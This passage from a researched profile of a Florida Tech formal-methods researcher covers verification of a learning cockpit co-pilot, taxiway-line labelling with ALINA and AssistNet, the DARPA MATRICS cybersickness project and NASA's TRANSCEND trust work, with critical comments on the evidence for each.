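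The AADL model covers the messages that the learning depends on and fixed rules such as the one for the safety range, but not the learning itself. Davis reports that the team proved each requirement again after adding a learning function. These proofs are good evidence for requirements that should hold whatever the pilot prefers, but they don't show that the co-pilot learns the right preferences.

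The evidence for that comes from simulation and is rather weak. The team used a scripted pilot, whose answers are more consistent than a real pilot's may be. The reported scores are also hard to reconcile with the preferences the co-pilot was meant to learn. In a table of preferences, the pilot wants level 1 alerts for Lidar but not for the IMU. Yet the example scores for low-level alerts are the wrong way round, at −1.00 for Lidar and 0.95 for the IMU. Elsewhere, the paper describes a scripted pilot who wants alerts only from level 2 upwards, which would explain the Lidar score but not the IMU one.

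The formal analysis produced a clearer result. The team used AMASE, a tool that extends AGREE to faults and unexpected behaviour, to see what happens if the pilot does not answer an alert. It found a counterexample with only two steps:

1. GPS is active and unreliable, with a level 1 error. Another sensor is reliable, and the pilot says nothing.
2. The GPS error has grown to level 2. The pilot still says nothing, and GPS is still active.

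This violates the property about unreliable active sensors. The pilot has not disagreed, the fault is not new, and a reliable sensor is available. The co-pilot keeps using a position it has judged to be wrong because it is waiting for permission to change.

If the pilot does not respond within five seconds, the 2025 co-pilot can switch to a reliable sensor by itself, provided the error is "within a safety threshold". The phrase sounds like a limit to small errors, but the rule probably applies to the largest ones, because the paper uses almost the same words for the range in which the co-pilot must always give an alert. If so, the rule would not help in the counterexample, where the errors are at levels 1 and 2. Ganeriwala and colleagues report trying the switch in X-Plane, but they do not report a proof about it.

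The rule also changes the pilot's authority. In 2021 the team followed the principle that the human always has the final authority, and under its contract the co-pilot could not change sensors without the pilot's agreement. In the 2025 paper the pilot still has ultimate authority, but for some errors the co-pilot treats five seconds of silence as permission. There is a good case for this, since the pilot may be ill or overloaded, and flying over a city with a wrong position is dangerous. But a pilot checking the warning against the view outside could easily take longer than five seconds, and might then not notice which sensor the aircraft was using.

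Trials with pilots could help settle whether five seconds is long enough, but neither paper reports any. The 2021 paper's only evidence from people is advice from an expert on human-autonomy teams and an earlier survey in which most pilots agreed that automation should follow crew resource management rules. The survey supports the general approach but doesn't measure how quickly pilots answer this co-pilot's alerts or how often they miss them.

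### More translators

The same collaboration continued in 2025, according to the *Publications* list on the Soar architecture's website. Ganeriwala, Bhattacharyya, Davis, Matessa, Neogi and others published an article in the journal *Systems Engineering* on combining architecture models, formal verification and human interaction for a learning agent.

Two other papers from 2025 deal with translation. In one, Ganeriwala, S. Wu, Bhattacharyya and F. E. Ritter evaluated how well large language models translate ACT-R and Soar models. Wu and Ritter had already worked on a related question without Bhattacharyya in *Comparing LLMs for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Model Development* (Wu, Souza and colleagues, 2024), which used ChatGPT-4 and Google Bard to help create a driving model in ACT-R and a model of educational skills in Soar. A language model could save much of the work of writing a translator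 for each pair of languages. But engineers would have to check its output every time, whereas they can prove a fixed translator correct once, as Neogi's group did.

The other paper, with M. Matsumuro and Ritter, is about formal verification in the Common Model of Cognition, a proposed account of what architectures such as Soar and ACT-R share. In 2026 Ganeriwala, Bhattacharyya and colleagues presented a translation from Soar to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. With such a tool, engineers could assign a probability that the pilot misses an alert, instead of assuming that the pilot always or never responds.

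## The ASSIST lab, funded projects and present role

Florida Institute of Technology lists Bhattacharyya as an associate professor in its Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science and as program chair for computer science and software engineering. Older university pages name the department Computer Engineering and Sciences. He teaches machine learning engineering with advanced software engineering, and formal methods with model-based software engineering.

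He directs the ASSIST (Assured Safety, Security, and Intent with Systematic Tactics) lab. An older Florida Tech page describes the lab's aim as using formal methods to verify intelligent systems or predict their behavior as they evolve, with applications including power grids and systems biology. His current profile also lists machine learning engineering, human factors and healthcare. His recent projects involve cameras and human users, which are much harder to model formally than an autopilot's states.

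The lab's students have worked on varied subjects. Jacob Bowers studied new ways to verify hybrid systems, partly for use in biology, and Milan Patel built a simulator of how internet-connected devices establish trust. Other students joined while working as engineers in industry. Several came from the Dubai campus of the Indian university BITS Pilani, including Parth Ganeriwala, first author of the 2025 paper on the learning co-pilot.

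Besides the AHMIIAS co-pilot project, Bhattacharyya has had smaller grants for Office of Naval Research projects on device security, involving officer cadets, and on tactical data links. He has also had funding for work on designing and maintaining fibre-optic systems.

### Labelling taxiway images

A camera system that guides an aircraft on the ground has to find the painted lines. Such systems usually learn from images in which someone has already marked the lines, and one model may need more than 100,000 such images. From July 2024 to July 2025, NASA Langley funded Bhattacharyya to automate more of the marking and to study when the resulting systems are reliable.

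His group already had AssistTaxi, a set of more than 300,000 video frames of taxiways and runways at two Florida airports, Melbourne and Grant-Valkaria. Shortly before the grant began, Khan, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *ALINA*, presented a program for labelling the taxiway lines. The program, the Advanced Line Identification and Notation Algorithm, uses ordinary image processing rather than machine learning:

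1. A person draws a trapezoid on the first frame of a video, around the area where lines should appear. ALINA uses the same trapezoid for every later frame.
2. ALINA stretches the trapezoid into a view from above, so that lines no longer seem to narrow with distance.
3. It describes each pixel by hue, saturation (the strength of the colour) and brightness, and rescales each value to run from 0 to 255. It keeps pixels with a saturation of at least 70 and a brightness of at least 170.
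4. It counts the remaining pixels in each column. If no column has at least 150, it records that the frame contains no line.
5. Otherwise, it starts at the centre of the line and collects the remaining pixels within a set distance, then repeats the search around each pixel it has collected.
6. It maps the collected pixels back onto the original frame and saves their coordinates.

The search covers a set distance around each pixel, so it can cross small gaps in worn paint. The minimum of 150 keeps out stray bright spots. When Khan and colleagues accepted any peak as a line, 83% of the results were false positives. A minimum of 75 reduced this to 22%, and 150 reduced it to zero.

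ALINA labelled 60,249 frames from three videos, which is roughly 50 minutes of computing at about 50 milliseconds a frame. The group's previous method took 120 milliseconds a frame and, more importantly, needed a person to draw a new region whenever the scene changed. A person would have to draw 120 regions for these videos with that method, compared with three for ALINA.

To measure accuracy, the team outlined the lines by hand in 120 frames and extracted their edges. ALINA found 98.45% of the edge pixels, and the previous method found 91.14%. This measure, called recall, ignores pixels labeled by mistake, so a program that marked every pixel as a line would score 100%. The false-positive test does not count these pixels either, because it checks only whether ALINA correctly decides that a line is present. Wrongly marked pixels matter because a model trained on the labels would learn from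 them too.

Khan and colleagues also cite the law of large numbers and the central limit theorem to argue that the 120 frames represent all 60,249. The versions they use assume independent samples from the same distribution, but the team chose its frames by watching the videos and picking points where the scene changed. That is a sensible way to cover a variety of scenes, though it doesn't show that ALINA would score 98.45% on the full set.

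Runway lines were much harder to label. They are mostly white, while taxiway lines are usually yellow, and ALINA's original filter would tend to discard white because it has very little saturation. In *Runway vs. Taxiway* (2025), Ganeriwala, Bhattacharyya and colleagues adjusted the colour thresholds and selected the region by hand, with limited success. ALINA missed segments when the propeller blocked them, found the right-hand line but not the left one, and often labelled background features such as the horizon.

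The team therefore sorted the images first, using AssistNet, a small neural network that classifies each image as a runway or a taxiway. Taxiway images then go to ALINA, and runway images would go to a separate labelling program the team had not yet developed. The first version of AssistNet, trained with 500 images, kept misclassifying the two surfaces. After the team added more images, cropped out the sky and surrounding land, and raised the resolution, it classified 99.5% of the validation images correctly.

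That figure probably overstates performance. The team had used validation results to guide each round of changes, so these images were not an independent test. Neighbouring video frames also look almost identical, so some validation images may have been near-copies of training images. In any case, telling a runway from a taxiway is much easier than finding the lines on either.

The NASA grant also paid for work on two ways to train models with fewer labelled images. Ganeriwala led the work on transfer learning, in which a model that already recognises road lanes is trained further on airport lines, ideally without losing its ability to recognise road lanes. Mohammed Abdul Hafeez Khan led the work on few-shot learning, in which a model should learn to recognise a new setting from only four or five images. No measured results were found for either approach.

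The group wanted images from difficult conditions as well as good ones, so one December morning Bhattacharyya and his students went up at sunrise in one of the university's Piper Archers to photograph the airport with glare on the camera. They also planned to take images at night, when taxiways have lights as well as painted lines. He wanted to see "what methods work, what methods fail", he said in ExpertFile's *NASA Grant Funds Research Exploring Methods of Training Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (2025). The failures would help the group design online monitors, programs that run alongside the vision system and alert a person when its performance drops. Bhattacharyya hoped for autonomous systems with which "we don't need to fear the unknown", meaning the moment when the system might fail.

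### MATRICS and cybersickness

A second project, the Modeling and Analysis Toolkit for Realizable Intrinsic Cognitive Security (MATRICS), aims to protect users of mixed-reality headsets, which add computer-generated images to the wearer's view of the real world. DARPA funds the project, which runs from July 2024 to 2027. According to Iowa State University's *MATRICS*, an enemy could flood a headset with information to make a soldier feel sick, or plant real objects to clutter the display. DARPA wants mathematical guarantees against such attacks before the armed forces rely on the equipment.

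Collins Aerospace leads the project. The other partners are the RTX Technology Research Center, Iowa State, and SIFT, which had worked with Bhattacharyya on the 2015 certification report. Florida Tech's share of the $8 million project is $304,000, or about 4%, according to the university's *Bhattacharyya Receives DARPA Funding to Help Combat Cybersickness*.

Bhattacharyya and two doctoral students, Ganeriwala and Candice Chambers, are studying cybersickness, which can cause dizziness, nausea, headaches and fatigue. They look at quantities software can measure, such as frame rate (images per second), latency (the delay before the picture responds to a movement) and optical flow (the apparent motion of the scene across the wearer's view). Bhattacharyya argues that if researchers know which values suit "normal people", a system can detect when a value goes out of range. The team uses existing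 physiological data to build formal models of the user, then tries to prove that a design detects and prevents this kind of attack.

Suppose a headset has to draw a new image at least every 15 milliseconds, but an attacker fills the scene with virtual objects so that each image takes 30 milliseconds. A model checker could determine whether the headset always removes enough objects to get back under the limit within a tenth of a second. If the headset always does, that result holds for every attack the model allows.

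However, a proof about the headset's values protects the wearer only as well as the physiological data behind the limit allow. Those data have to come from experiments on people, who differ in how easily they feel sick. Each value could also stay within its own range while the combination makes someone ill.

In the first phase of DARPA's programme, the teams concentrate on models and proofs. In the second, they build prototypes with commercial headsets to test whether the guarantees are useful. By 2026 Bhattacharyya and his colleagues had published several papers from the project. One, at that year's NASA Formal Methods Symposium, analyses stochastic cognitive models, which include chance. "Can Someone Prove Your Operator Won't Get Distracted?" introduces formal methods to human-factors specialists.

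### TRANSCEND and the meaning of trust

Bhattacharyya leads TRANSCEND with Meredith Carroll, a professor of aviation human factors at Florida Tech. The name stands for Trustworthy Resilient Autonomous Agents for Safe City Transportation in the Evolving New Decade. The project runs from August 2025 to 2028 under NASA's University Leadership Initiative. NASA announced up to $20.7 million over three years for three university teams combined, but gave no separate figure for Florida Tech's team.

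The original partners were Penn State, Stanford, the University of Florida, North Carolina A&T, Santa Fe College, Collins Aerospace and ResilienX, a company in Syracuse, New York. Florida Tech's *Transcend* now also lists the University of Alabama. Florida Tech's *Meet the Team* lists Amy Pritchett of Penn State and Marco Pavone of Stanford among the co-investigators.

The project deals with software for advanced air mobility, which includes air taxis and drones. The software monitors, assesses and reduces risks while aircraft are operating, which the team calls in-time system-wide safety assurance. Because machine learning would produce some of the software's behaviour, the safety system itself may be wrong, and its users need to know how far to rely on it.

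Carroll and Bhattacharyya explained in Florida Tech's *NASA Asks Researchers to Help Define Trustworthiness in Autonomous Systems* that engineers and operators mean different things by "trustworthy". Engineers measure whether a system performs as designed, while operators, such as pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance staff, rely on it to perform as they expect.

For example, a traffic monitor might meet its specification by always giving a warning 30 seconds before two aircraft come too close. A controller who sees two air taxis converging may expect the warning a minute ahead. When it doesn't come, she may wrongly conclude either that the monitor is broken, and ignore its later warnings, or that the aircraft are safe.

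TRANSCEND therefore aims for systems that are "trustworthy, believed, and relied upon". The outputs should be accurate and robust, operators should believe them to an appropriate degree, and the information should arrive in time for someone to act on it. A proof that software meets its specification helps only with accuracy and robustness.

When Florida Tech announced the project in May 2025, Bhattacharyya asked how to "convey assumptions for trust, from design time to operation," so that people can trust learning-enabled systems and "know when they're going to fail." The 2021 proofs for his own co-pilot, for example, assumed that the pilot would answer every alert, but a pilot using the system might well not have known that the proofs depended on this. With a learned component, the assumption may be that the camera's view resembles the training images, which is much harder to write down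 or check in flight.

Bhattacharyya's public statements are mostly about his own projects, and none were found on AI risk or regulation beyond aviation. Sandip Ray, who leads the University of Florida's part of TRANSCEND, has spoken more broadly, saying in the university's *Dr. Bhunia Works on NASA Project to Improve Safety and Trustworthiness* that "not many people realize there are safety issues in AI."

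The team has divided its work into four technical challenges, which Florida Tech's *TRANSCEND Technical Challenge Areas* sets out:

- **Models and measures of trust.** The team is comparing how specialists in human factors, formal methods, machine learning and explainable AI define and measure trust, in order to build a common theory.
- **Design methods and tools.** It is developing ways to examine a system's trustworthiness, including formal verification, vision-language models and simulator studies with human operators.
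- **Integration and evaluation.** With its industry partners, it plans to combine these methods and demonstrate them in simulated air-mobility operations.
- **A safety case.** It is building a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a learning-enabled system can do its safety job. The team plans to turn this into a Safety Case Toolkit for engineers.

A safety case for the traffic monitor might start from the claim that controllers receive every necessary warning in time to act. Supporting this claim would require a proof that the fixed part of the software passes on each warning, test data on how often the learned part misses a conflict, and simulator trials of how quickly controllers respond. The safety case must also show that the proof, data and trials rest on compatible assumptions. If the tests covered only clear weather and the simulator trials used fog, the argument has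 a gap even if each result is sound.

Bhattacharyya and Carroll hope the toolkit will provide a basis for certifying learning-enabled autonomous systems, though the FAA is not a listed partner. Engineers could still use it to find missing evidence before they approach a regulator.

No published research results from TRANSCEND have been found as of late 2026. Florida Tech describes mostly training and outreach in the project's first year, though students also presented research posters at the annual review on 24 June 2026. In May, the Florida Tech and University of Florida teams taught eight non-technical staff from Santa Fe College about AI and machine learning. At a summer academy, high school students monitored automated flight controls, made decisions about the flight plan and then discussed how much they trusted the system.
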